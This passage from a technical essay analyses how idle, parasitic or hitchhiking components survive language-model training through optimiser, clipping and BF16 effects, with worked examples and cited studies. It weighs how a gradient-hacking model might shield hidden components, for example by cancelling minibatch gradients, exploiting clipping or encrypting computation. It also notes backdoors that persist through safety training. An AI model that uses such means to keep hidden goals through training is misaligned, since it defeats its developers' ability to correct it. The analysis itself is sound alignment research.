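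The same thing appears to have happened in OLMoE-1B-7B, a published language model trained for about 1.22 million steps. Liu and colleagues found 251 rows of almost zero size, and none of the corresponding tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. The tokens may have appeared elsewhere, since the model was trained on 5.13 trillion tokens. But 250 of the rows had nearly the same size, about $3.4 \times 10^{-12}$, which is close to what decay alone would produce. Their size had halved about 38 times, compared with the roughly 70 times expected if the learning rate had stayed at its peak throughout training.

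Whether a weight is idle depends on everything the network uses it for. Some models use the same table to read tokens and to predict them. At every step such a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the loss gradient affects even the rows of tokens that never occur. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 published model repositories. Of the 190 with separate tables, 67 had near-zero input rows for tokens that ordinary text can produce, compared with none of the 101 with a shared table.

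Shrinking weights need not weaken a component's effect, because a normalisation layer may scale its output back up. A common type, RMSNorm, divides a list of numbers $h$ by its root-mean-square size $r$, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero:

$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{r^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The layer then multiplies each number by a learned weight, which the table below leaves out. The table shows how a component that supplies all of $h$ and starts with $r = 1$ would decay at the half-life of 23,100 steps, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$.

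| Steps | Size before normalisation | Size after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 77,000 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 154,000 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 230,000 | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| 307,000 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

The component loses 99 per cent of its size with almost no change in its effect. This protection works only if nothing else contributes much to $h$. If $h$ also contains a useful signal of constant size, the component's share of $h$ falls as its weights shrink.

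A row that has shrunk even further can cause numerical overflow when its token finally appears. In models that replace some or all attention layers with certain gated layers, the small divisors in successive normalisation layers can enlarge the gradient by more than 30 orders of magnitude. When Liu and colleagues continued training one such model on Telugu text, rows that had never affected the original training loss produced overflow that caused gradients to be discarded on about 20 per cent of steps.

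### How much of a language model is idle

Estimates of the number of idle neurons depend on the model and the sample size. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 per cent of neurons never activated on a large and varied dataset. These neurons might have been dead, or might have responded to patterns too rare to occur in the sample.

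In the 2026 experiments by Cetin and colleagues, more than 30 per cent of neurons stayed inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens. But these models used ReLU gates and a penalty on activations, which both favour inactivity, and a neuron that is inactive in one step may be active in another. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons inactive on one example stayed inactive across a whole test set, so inactivity on a small sample is poor evidence that a neuron is dead.

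Studies that prune entire layers seem to show that much more of the network is unnecessary. *SimDiff* (2026) reports that LLaMA2-7B kept over 91 per cent of its performance after a quarter of its layers were removed. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) reports that the larger LLaMA3-70B kept about 95 per cent of its average benchmark performance with 20 per cent pruned, and about 91 per cent with 30 per cent pruned.

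The measured effect of removing layers depends heavily on the test, however. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and retrained it on answers from the original model. The pruned model kept nearly 90 per cent of the original's performance on tasks with a fixed set of answers, but only about 63 per cent on tasks that required it to write out an answer. Removing even a single layer sometimes caused sharp drops in mathematics and coding, though a few layers had little effect.

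Benchmark scores also differ from the loss that training lowers. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, after the pruning method SLEB removes layers from LLaMA-2-7B. On a collection of web text, perplexity was 13.0 with three layers removed, 16.4 with six, 21.4 with nine and 43.9 with twelve, which means the loss rose from about 2.56 to 3.78. These layers were lowering the loss, so they were not free riders by the definition used here. Idle components seem more likely among individual neurons and embedding rows than among whole layers.

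### How long unused behaviour survives

Fine-tuning, or further training on narrower data, can leave a learned behaviour without any examples. Luo, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), using an artificial language whose grammar offered several equivalent ways to express each symbol. They trained transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these forms. The models soon stopped producing the omitted forms but could still interpret them in a given text, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

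Luo and colleagues propose that the average gradient suppressed the output, while accumulated noise caused the slower loss of the underlying ability. They tested this by varying the learning rate $\eta$. Under Adam, each step has a size of about $\eta$, so steady movement should cover a given distance in a time proportional to $1/\eta$, and random movement in a time proportional to $1/\eta^2$. The suppression matched the prediction for steady movement, and the later loss matched the one for random movement. Reducing the learning rate tenfold would therefore make the suppression take ten times as long and the loss a hundred times as long.

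They also changed the loss to stop penalising tokens that were already unlikely enough. This kept the suppression from going further, but the underlying ability faded on the same curve as before. The gradient on the ability was therefore zero only on average. The ability probably shared weights with computations still in use, so minibatch noise could alter it, while the unused embedding rows were unaffected by that noise.

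Weight decay sped up the loss when its timescale, about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, was shorter than that of the noise. Fine-tuning often uses low learning rates, which make this timescale long. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, an idle weight has a half-life of about 693,000 steps, so a fine-tuning run of 5,000 steps would shrink it by only 0.5 per cent.

Luo and colleagues found a similar but shorter delay in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after about step 100. It recovered its French immediately if French text returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less readily if the text returned later.

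Other studies find that unused behaviour fades, though at different speeds. *Hubble* (2025) inserted certain passages into the training text 256 times. The models' memory of them peaked once all the copies had appeared, then declined during further training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on unrelated examples after both had learned a target behaviour. The behaviour faded more slowly in the version that had an extra stage of training before alignment training, but this was a single run.

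A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It is closer to the exception in the exposure dilemma. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites studies in which backdoors survived later training, including reinforcement learning meant to make the model safe.

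## Components with weak, rare or noisy gradients

A component that causes errors on even a few training examples has a gradient, so training pushes against it. But if the push is weak, training may end before removing more than a small part of the component.

### Frequency, harm and curvature

The average gradient on a component is the fraction of examples on which it acts, multiplied by its average gradient on those examples. Suppose a component of strength $s$ adds $s$ to the network's otherwise correct answer on a fraction $q$ of the examples. If the loss is half the squared error, the component adds $\frac{1}{2}qs^2$ to the average loss, and its gradient is $qs$. At a learning rate of 0.1, a component that acts on every example loses half its strength in about seven steps. One that acts on one example in 100,000 takes about 693,000 steps, so a run of 100,000 steps would remove less than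 10 per cent of it.

The same arithmetic holds for any component near a minimum of the loss. There the loss is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, and each step multiplies the strength by

$$1 - \eta\lambda$$

The removal rate is therefore the learning rate $\eta$ times the curvature $\lambda$, and the strength halves about every $0.69/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. In the rare case above, $\lambda$ is 0.00001. A component that acts on every example but changes the answer by only 0.003 times its strength has about the same curvature, so it lasts about as long.

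Raising the learning rate speeds this up, but too high a rate makes training unstable in steep directions. If the largest curvature in the network is 10, any rate above 0.2 makes the weights overshoot the minimum and land farther from it than they started. Even at a rate of 0.2, the rare component would need about 350,000 steps to lose half its strength. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here a million, is the condition number, and a network with a high one is badly conditioned. Millidge concedes in the Conjecture essay that free-riding subnetworks could persist in such a network.

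In this simple model, a component that training removes slowly can also do only limited harm on average. Suppose a component starts at strength 1 and keeps more than 37 per cent of it through 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Its curvature must be below 0.0001, so it adds less than 0.00005 to the average loss. It could still cause a serious error on a few inputs.

### How Adam treats small and rare slopes

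Adam moves each weight by about $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$, where $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradients and $v$ is a running average of their squares. A constant gradient therefore gives a full step of size $\eta$, even when the gradient is small. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, point out an exception for gradients far below $10^{-8}$, the constant that Adam adds to the denominator. A constant gradient of $10^{-12}$ gives only about a ten-thousandth of a full step.

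A steady slope of 0.00001 is well above that constant. With a learning rate of 0.0003, Adam would remove a component of strength 1 with this slope in roughly 3,300 steps. Plain gradient descent would take 693,000 steps just to halve it.

Rare slopes gain less. Suppose a weight has slope $g$ on a fraction $q$ of the steps and zero on the others. The average slope is $qg$ and the average squared slope is $qg^2$, so the average Adam step, as a share of a full one, is

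$$\frac{qg}{\sqrt{q g^2}} = \sqrt{q}$$

Under plain SGD, the weight moves at a fraction $q$ of full speed. For $q = 0.01$, that is 0.01 of full speed, compared with 0.1 under Adam. Here $q$ is the fraction of steps, not examples, in which the component acts. With a thousand examples per minibatch, a component that acts on one example in a million acts in about one minibatch in a thousand.

The formula assumes that $v$ averages over many of these rare events. Adam's $\beta_2$ sets the length of that average, which is about $1/(1-\beta_2)$ training steps. PyTorch's default of 0.999 gives about 1,000 steps. Miahi and Belilovsky list Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 among the language models trained with 0.95, which gives only about 20. The table shows the average step as a fraction of a full step when the events are evenly spaced and $m$ averages over the usual ten training steps.

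| Fraction of steps with a slope | SGD | $\sqrt{q}$ | Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.058 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.0058 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0032 | 0.00058 |

With the short memory, each event's contribution to $v$ decays away before the next event arrives. Each event then moves the weight by a fixed total of about 5.8 full steps, so the average is again proportional to $q$. It is still almost six times the SGD figure.

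Adagrad, an older optimiser, divides each slope by the square root of the sum of all past squared slopes. If a parameter has a constant slope on a fraction $q$ of steps and zero slope on the rest, its total movement after $T$ steps is about $2\eta\sqrt{qT}$, so the square-root advantage holds however rare those steps are. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents Adagrad as a remedy for infrequent features, whose parameters may still be far from their best values when a falling learning rate has almost stopped training.

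A short memory for $v$ can also cause instability if $m$ has a longer memory. While the gradient is zero, the ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ changes by a factor of $\beta_1/\sqrt{\beta_2}$ per step, where $\beta_1$ sets the memory of $m$. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the ratio shrinks by about 8 per cent per step, but with $\beta_1 = 0.99$ it grows by 1.6 per cent, so the weight's updates get larger. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) analyses a variant of Adam in which such updates can grow without bound before the next nonzero gradient.

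### When noise exceeds the slope

The weights of a component usually have slopes from other sources too, such as errors elsewhere in the network, and these vary between minibatches. If the average slope is $\mu$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, Miahi and Belilovsky's approximation for the average Adam step, as a share of a full one, is

$$\frac{|\mu|}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

Adam therefore enlarges a small slope only if the noise is small as well. Suppose the component with curvature 0.00001 starts at strength 1, and its slope varies between minibatches with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average slope is then a thousandth of the noise. The table shows what happens in 100,000 steps.

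| Optimiser | Learning rate | Average shrinkage | Typical random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.095 |

Under both optimisers, the component drifts randomly about three times as far as it shrinks, and it may well end the run stronger than it began. Without noise, Adam would have removed it in 3,300 steps.

Longer training doesn't fully solve this, because the slope weakens as the component shrinks while the noise stays the same. Under SGD, the strength eventually fluctuates randomly around zero with a typical size of $\sigma\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, which is 0.71 here. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 lowers this to 0.22 but makes the approach to zero ten times slower. Larger minibatches reduce the noise without slowing the approach, but they require more computation per step.

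Millidge suggests that a gradient hacker might exploit minibatches by raising the loss on some examples and lowering it on others so that the updates cancel. To be protected at every step, it would need the right mix of examples in each minibatch, which random sampling doesn't provide. If the gradients cancel only over the whole dataset, the gradient hacker still drifts at random. Small changes in its strength would also lower the loss on some examples by as much in total as they raise it on others.

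### Credit for whole responses in reinforcement learning

In supervised training, a language model gets a separate error for each token. In reinforcement learning, it often gets one score for a response of thousands of tokens. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, contrast the roughly constant amount of outside information per response in reinforcement learning with an amount that grows with the number of tokens in supervised training. They give the policy gradient, the slope of the expected reward, as the average of

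$$(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives that response, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward for several responses to the same prompt. If $R$ is above $b$, the update makes every choice in the response more likely, including choices that did not contribute to the success.

Suppose a component makes the model write "so" instead of "therefore" half the time, and the choice doesn't affect the reward. The model succeeds half the time, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline is 0.5. The probability of "so" is the sigmoid of a single number. The gradient with respect to that number is $+0.25$ after a success with "so" or a failure with "therefore", and $-0.25$ in the other two cases. All four cases are equally likely, so the expected gradient is zero.

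Individual updates still move the number by 0.025 at a learning rate of 0.1. After 1,600 responses, chance has typically moved it by nearly 1, and the component has gained or lost influence as a result. A movement of 1 changes the probability of "so" from 50 per cent to 73 or 27 per cent.

A slightly harmful choice does almost as well for a long time. If writing "so" lowered the success rate by one percentage point, the expected slope would be $-0.0025$, a hundredth the size of the slope from a single response. It would take about 10,000 responses for this steady push to match the random movement. A better baseline reduces the noise when some prompts are easier than others, but it can't separate the effects of choices within one response.

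Mukherjee and colleagues compared each new gradient with the accumulated average of earlier ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In reinforcement learning, the similarity was $-0.007$. They attribute the difference to the changing data, since the model generates new responses after every reinforcement learning update. Sampling noise would have the same effect, because independent random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

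### Gradient clipping

Most training runs limit the size of the gradient to avoid sudden large steps. Millidge lists this as a weakness, since a component with very large weights would need many clipped steps to change much. The usual method, clipping by overall norm, multiplies every slope by the same factor when the length of the whole gradient exceeds a limit. Suppose the gradient has two slopes, 3 for a useful weight and 4 for a parasite's weight, and the limit is 1. The gradient's length is 5, so the slopes become 0.6 and 0.8. Clipping slows both weights by the same factor, so it gives the parasite no special protection.

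Clipping each parameter's gradient separately favours some components. With a limit of 1, gradients of 1 and 100 both become 1, so a parasite with a gradient of 100 gets only a hundredth of the correction it would get without clipping. A component's size matters under either clipping method, as Millidge says. At a learning rate of 0.1, no weight can move by more than 0.1 per step, so a weight of 1,000 needs at least 10,000 steps to reach zero.

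Clipping the norm also shrinks the gradients of minibatches that exceed the limit, while smaller gradients keep their full effect. If a parasite causes a slope of 100 in one minibatch out of a hundred and none in the others, its average slope is 1. With the norm clipped at 1, that average falls to 0.01. Under SGD, clipping can therefore weaken the correction of a component that does rare but severe damage. Adam undoes most of this effect because it rescales the slopes of each weight after clipping. Designers can check for the problem by having the training software record which gradients it clips.

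### Whether better preconditioning removes the refuge

A preconditioner rescales the gradient to make up for differences in curvature. Newton's method, the standard example, divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction. For the component with strength 1 and curvature 0.00001, the slope is also 0.00001, so the method takes a step of 1, which removes the component at once. Millidge is right that such methods would remove the refuge if the loss is exactly quadratic and the slopes are exact.

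Noise changes the result because the preconditioner divides it by the same small number, turning a minibatch error of 0.01 in the slope into an error of 1,000 in the step. Averaging over a million minibatches would reduce the error to the size of the correct step. Practical methods therefore limit how much they enlarge any slope, often by adding a constant to the curvature. With a constant of 0.001, each full step removes only about 1 per cent of this component, which is still far faster than SGD, but the noise is also enlarged about a thousandfold. Better preconditioning can correct for poor scaling, but it can't supply information about a component that the minibatches rarely contain.

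Adam is a limited preconditioner. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced it, describes its rescaling as more conservative than that of natural gradient descent, which uses a fuller measure of the network's sensitivity. Adam also rescales each weight separately, so it can't scale two directions differently when they involve the same weights. Suppose the loss is steep in the sum of two weights and nearly flat in their difference. As long as noise keeps disturbing the sum, both weights keep getting large gradients, so Adam takes small steps along the flat direction too.

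### Updates too small to store

Much language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can erase small weight updates. The next BF16 number below 1 is about 0.9961. If an update lowers a weight stored in BF16 from 1 to 0.999, rounding to the nearest BF16 number returns it to 1. A thousand such updates would reduce the weight to zero in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 they leave it at 1.

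*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) measures how often rounding erases weight updates in models that control robots. Rounding always erases an update smaller than 1/512 of the weight. With Adam, it erased 79 to 99 per cent of updates at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 96 to 99.95 per cent at 0.00001. In two of the training programs, it also erased weight decay, which would otherwise have shrunk the weights of idle components.

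The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format with spacing 65,536 times finer than BF16's. The network computes with a BF16 copy, while small updates accumulate in the master copy until they change the rounded value. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that this takes about 13 consistent steps for a weight of 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.000003. An alternative is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. In a pretraining experiment in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), stochastic rounding brought the performance of BF16 weights close to that of FP32 weights.

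Master weights keep updates from being lost, but updates can still be delayed in reaching the BF16 copy that usually generates responses in reinforcement learning. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports that only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of this copy's weights changed per step in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and that the copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master. In one test on 64 logic puzzles, a single update raised an FP32 copy's accuracy from 17 to 84 per cent, while the BF16 copy stayed at 19 per cent through three updates.

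The gradient in such systems comes from the rounded copy, so a parasite already weakened in the master may keep its full effect on the responses for about a hundred steps. If the learning rate falls towards zero, the copy can stop changing while the master still moves, and the parasite could then remain in the version that people use. Gao and Gao's remedy combines unbiased rounding with computing the loss on the same copy that generates the responses. In 25 matched comparisons with ordinary rounding, it did better by more than one percentage point in 18 and worse by more than one point in one.

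### How much of a language model reinforcement learning changes

Many components from earlier training might survive reinforcement learning if it left most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted differences below 0.00001 as no change and found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. In one model they followed through training, 72 per cent of the weights never changed, and another 8 per cent changed but returned to their starting values.

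They suggest that the model learns from responses to which it already assigns high probability, so its weights need little adjustment. Removing the penalty for departing from the original model only reduced the share of unchanged weights from 69.8 to 68.8 per cent.

Other researchers give rounding a larger role. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of the weights had nonzero gradients at each step, yet about 99 per cent kept the same BF16 value from one step to the next, so most of the unchanged weights did have gradients. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken*, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also report that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found little sparsity with weights stored in 32 bits.

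But Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't explain the pattern, because the training software they studied accumulates gradients and keeps the optimiser's records in FP32. Using a test suited to BF16, they found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights also overlapped across five runs from the same starting model. In one block of the network, about 58 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, against roughly 43 per cent expected by chance. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained model steers updates towards low-curvature directions, and that rounding then hides the smallest updates.

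A calculation suggests that rounding alone does not explain why some weights keep their BF16 values. For a weight of 0.01, the rounding threshold is about 0.00004. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 400 full Adam steps in the same direction would move the master weight by 0.0004, ten times the threshold. If the gradients were pure noise, the typical movement would be only 0.00002, and the rounded weight would usually stay the same. A weight that keeps its BF16 value through a long run has probably had no strong, consistent push in one direction.

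The optimiser also affects how much weights with weak gradients change. When Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, changed about 9 per cent of the weights, while SGD changed about 0.01 per cent. The average test scores were 55.6 with AdamW and 55.8 with SGD. SGD doesn't scale up small gradients, so weights with weak gradients hardly move, and those movements evidently weren't necessary for learning the task.

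An unchanged weight is still weak evidence that a component survived, since changing one connection can disable a whole circuit. Mukherjee and colleagues' 2025 paper found changes spread across nearly all the weight matrices, so few large circuits would have been left completely unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues measured directly how well old abilities survived. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier performance than models trained to the same level on the new task by supervised fine-tuning. Neither the number of changed weights nor the size of the changes consistently predicted what a model forgot. The best predictor was how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from those of the original model.

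## Components bound up with useful computation

A component can have a strong, steady gradient and still survive, because the same error also changes the rest of the network. The parasite in the second section read an input $z$ that no other part of the network used, so training could reduce the harm only by weakening the parasite. Now let it read $x$ instead, so that the network computes

$$y = wx + vhx$$

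The task is still to return $x$, which has mean 0 and variance 1, so the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w + vh - 1)^2$. Training again starts at $w = 1$, $v = 0.5$ and $h = 0.4$. At these values, every answer is 20 per cent too large, and deleting the parasite would bring the loss to zero.

### Compensation

Write $e = w + vh - 1$ for the excess. The slope for $w$ is $e$, so $w$ falls at the rate $e$, while the product $vh$ falls at the rate $e(v^2 + h^2)$. The useful weight therefore makes a share of the correction equal to

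$$\frac{1}{1 + v^2 + h^2}$$

This share is 71 per cent at the start and rises as the two links shrink. The table shows where training ends in continuous time.

| | $w$ | $vh$ | Loss | Loss after deleting the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| End | 0.853 | 0.147 | 0 | 0.011 |

The useful weight has made about three quarters of the correction, and the component keeps most of its strength. Deleting the component would have helped at the start but would now do harm, because the rest of the network has adjusted to it. It therefore no longer counts as a parasite, even though its computation is the same as before. A weaker component would lose an even smaller share of its strength. If both links started at 0.1, the useful weight would make 98 per cent of the correction.

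Any values of $w$ and $vh$ that add up to 1 give zero loss, and weight decay has a slight preference among them. If the two links are equal and $p = vh$, the squared weights add up to

$$(1-p)^2 + 2p = 1 + p^2$$

Removing the component would minimise the sum, but at $p = 0.147$ this would reduce it by only 2 per cent. The loss gradient also counteracts the decay, because shrinking the weights makes the answers too small. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, halving this component would take about 136,000 steps, compared with 11,600 for an idle component with two links. Halving this component again would take almost twice as long as the first time.

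Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, observed a similar dependence in a language model. They divided the neurons in each layer into two groups. Text repeated many times in the training data updated only the "memorisation" neurons, and all other text updated only the rest. Removing the memorisation neurons raised the loss on new text, even though the split should have left the model's general ability intact, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation. The memorisation neurons were active while the other neurons learned, so their output affected the errors that the others adjusted to. In the small example, training only $w$ would bring it to $w = 0.8$ and make the network depend on the component even more.

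A network can't adjust to a component in this way if the component is often absent. Suppose training switches the component off at random in half of the steps. The average loss is then

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(w + vh - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(w-1)^2$$

which is zero only at $w = 1$ and $vh = 0$. Random switching restores the pressure on the component. Ghosal and colleagues' own method relies partly on this effect, since it activates each memorisation neuron on only some of the training sequences.

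### Weights that serve two purposes

The component in that example has its own weights, but a hitchhiker shares them with useful computation. Let a single weight $s$ carry both. The useful task has loss $\frac{1}{2}(s-1)^2$, and the side effect adds a cost of $0.05s^2$. The slopes of the two terms are $s - 1$ and $0.1s$, which cancel at

$$s = \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.909$$

Training converges there with 83 per cent of the side cost remaining. Setting $s$ to zero would remove that cost but raise the total loss from 0.045 to 0.5.

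The more sensitive the useful task is to $s$, the less the hitchhiker shrinks. If the useful loss is $\frac{1}{2}k(s-1)^2$, training converges to $s = k/(k+0.1)$, which is 0.999 for $k = 100$.

Adding a parameter $r$ that changes only the side effect makes the side effect's penalty $0.05(s-r)^2$. The total loss can then reach zero, at $s = r = 1$. But the curvature for $r$ is 0.1, compared with 1 for the useful task, so $r$ converges about ten times more slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, the useful part closes half of its remaining gap in about six steps, while $r$ takes about 77. A short run could therefore end with much of the penalty remaining, even though adjusting $r$ can remove it without changing the useful part.

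In general, a hitchhiker lasts when no available small change lowers its cost without causing a greater loss elsewhere. If $U$ is the useful loss and $C$ is the hitchhiker's cost, training rests only where

$$\nabla U = -\nabla C$$

This has to hold for every parameter. If a weight affects the cost but not the useful loss, the cost's slope with respect to that weight must be zero. A hitchhiker whose cost still has a slope must also be keeping the useful computation slightly away from its best setting, as it does at $s = 0.909$.

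EleutherAI's summary considers whether a gradient hacker could use such a dependence on purpose, by making another part of the network rely on the component it wants to protect. The summary calls this "pretty unstable", because the component's current setting would also have to be the best one for the part that relies on it. In the shared-weight example, training on the useful task moves $s$ towards 1, so it would destroy a hidden computation that needed $s = 0.7$.

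Averaging over examples can create the same kind of balance. Suppose a component adds $s$ to every answer. This is a useful correction on 60 per cent of the examples, where the right amount to add is 1, and an error on the other 40 per cent, where the right amount is 0. The average loss is

$$0.3(s-1)^2 + 0.2s^2$$

and training rests at $s = 0.6$. A minibatch with an unusual number of harmed examples pushes $s$ down, but later minibatches push it back. The component doesn't drift away as the weight on a flat average loss did in the fifth section, because here the average loss curves upwards on both sides of 0.6.

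Benefit on some examples can offset harm on others only while the network has no usable signal that separates the two groups. With such a signal, a weight that reduces the component's output only on the harmed examples would have a slope of $-0.24$, so training would quickly use it.

### The encryption thought experiment

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose the weights of a network implemented such a computer, and the encrypted program did both useful and useless work. Almost any small change to the weights would turn the result into nonsense, so gradient descent could not remove only the useless work. This would be an extreme case of the shared weight above, with a very large $k$.

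However, very high curvature is a problem for the hitchhiker. At a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent is unstable in any direction with curvature above 20, so training would push the network out of such a narrow valley. Another problem is that encryption works on discrete bits. If each unit stored a bit in a way that tolerated small errors, small changes to its weights would have no effect, so noise or weight decay could gradually alter them. One version of the thought experiment therefore adds constant noise to every neuron and keeps the weights small. Weakening them further would then raise the risk of a wrong bit, so the loss gradient would oppose it.

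Even a perfect version would protect only the inside of the computation. Its results must leave the encrypted part in readable form to affect the loss, and the rest of the network could then learn to correct the harmful ones, for example by memorising the cases in which the encrypted program fails. This would lower the loss but leave the hidden program in place.

The stronger objection is that training is unlikely to build such a structure. Gradient descent works through small changes that each lower the loss, and a partly built encryption scheme produces only noise. The thought experiment shows that inseparable computations are possible, but it gives no reason to expect them.

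### Gradient starvation

A mixed solution may also persist simply because it already works well. Training builds new computations in response to errors, so a network that makes few errors gets little gradient toward a cleaner replacement. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It describes a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs that had been altered so that brightness indicated the animal. The network learned to use brightness but not the whiskers and edges that were still in the pictures.

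*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane that a network of 500 hidden units has to sort into two classes. When a slight shift of the points makes it possible to separate the classes with a straight line, the network relies on the horizontal position alone. Without the shift it uses both directions. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to

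$$\frac{1}{1 + e^m}$$

where $m$ is the score in favour of the correct class. The value is 0.5 when the network has no preference. Once the first feature has raised $m$ to 5 it is 0.0067, so a second feature present in the same example gets about 75 times less gradient.

To see what starvation does to a hitchhiker, let a mixed component of strength $s$ carry a side cost, and let a clean replacement $p$ do the same useful work without one:

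$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s + p - 1)^2 + c\,s^2$$

The replacement is the product of two equal links and starts at 0.0001. If the mixed component has already settled, the replacement grows more slowly, by a factor of $(1+2c)/2c$, than it would alone. The table gives the approximate time the replacement needs to take over half of the task at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Situation | Error left at the start | Steps |
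|---|---|---|
| No mixed component | 1 | 46 |
| Side cost $c = 0.05$ | 0.091 | 507 |
| Side cost $c = 0.0005$ | 0.001 | 46,000 |
| No side cost | 0 | never |

As long as the side cost is above zero, the replacement eventually takes over the whole task and the mixed component disappears. Starvation therefore delays the removal of a harmful hitchhiker, for longer when the side cost is smaller, and makes a harmless one permanent. The grokking experiments show that a cleaner circuit can form after a network has fitted its training data, though weight decay probably helped in those experiments. The model also makes replacement easier than it may be in a real network, because both links already exist and only have to grow. A real replacement might need several new parts that lower the loss only once they are all in place.

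### Tessellating Hills

In the examples so far, the useful computation is already in place. A toy model from 2020 called Tessellating Hills explores whether locally rewarded changes can also hold back further improvement. It tests an idea from *Demons in Imperfect Search*, a post that imagines a ball rolling downhill past bumps that come to steer it. The loss is

$$L(x) = -x_0 + \epsilon \sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j\, S_j(x)$$

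The first term rewards an increase in $x_0$ without limit. Each $S_j$ is a fixed random pattern of hills and valleys, made of five sine waves and repeating in every direction. The side coordinate $x_j$ sets the height of $S_j$. All the coordinates start at zero, so with $\epsilon = 0.0025$ the patterns are almost flat at first.

If the path tends to pass through places where $S_j$ is negative, the gradient increases $x_j$. This deepens the pattern's valleys, which may then guide the path through more such places. Suppose the pattern's steepest slope along $x_0$ is 4. At $x_j = 10$, the pattern can cancel only a tenth of the steady downhill slope, but at $x_j = 100$ it can cancel all of that slope and create a barrier.

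In the published run, $x_0$ rose steadily for about 2,500 steps while the side coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns grew rapidly. After about 4,000 steps the search was stuck in a local valley, although much lower points lay farther along $x_0$.

The result doesn't show that competing patterns evolved. A version with a single side coordinate also slowed down for some random seeds, and with only one pattern there is nothing to select between. The search may have got stuck on the first ridge that ran at a suitable angle. Commenters on *Demons in Imperfect Search* draw the same distinction between an ordinary local minimum and a process that systematically favours some obstacles over others.

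The model resembles a neural network in that a network component with two links also grows faster as it gets stronger, but the resemblance is otherwise loose. The model's 17 coordinates don't process any data, its loss has no lower limit, and the formula itself makes each pattern grow with its coordinate. Each gradient step also has a fixed length, plus random noise of about the same size. As the side slopes get steeper, they take up more of that fixed length, leaving less for $x_0$.

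The gradient strengthens the patterns in the toy example, so they are not parasites that survive against it. Flattening a pattern while the search sits in one of its valleys would generally raise the loss, so a deletion test would class the pattern as useful. But the run would have reached a much lower loss without the pattern, which a deletion test can't detect.

### Superposition

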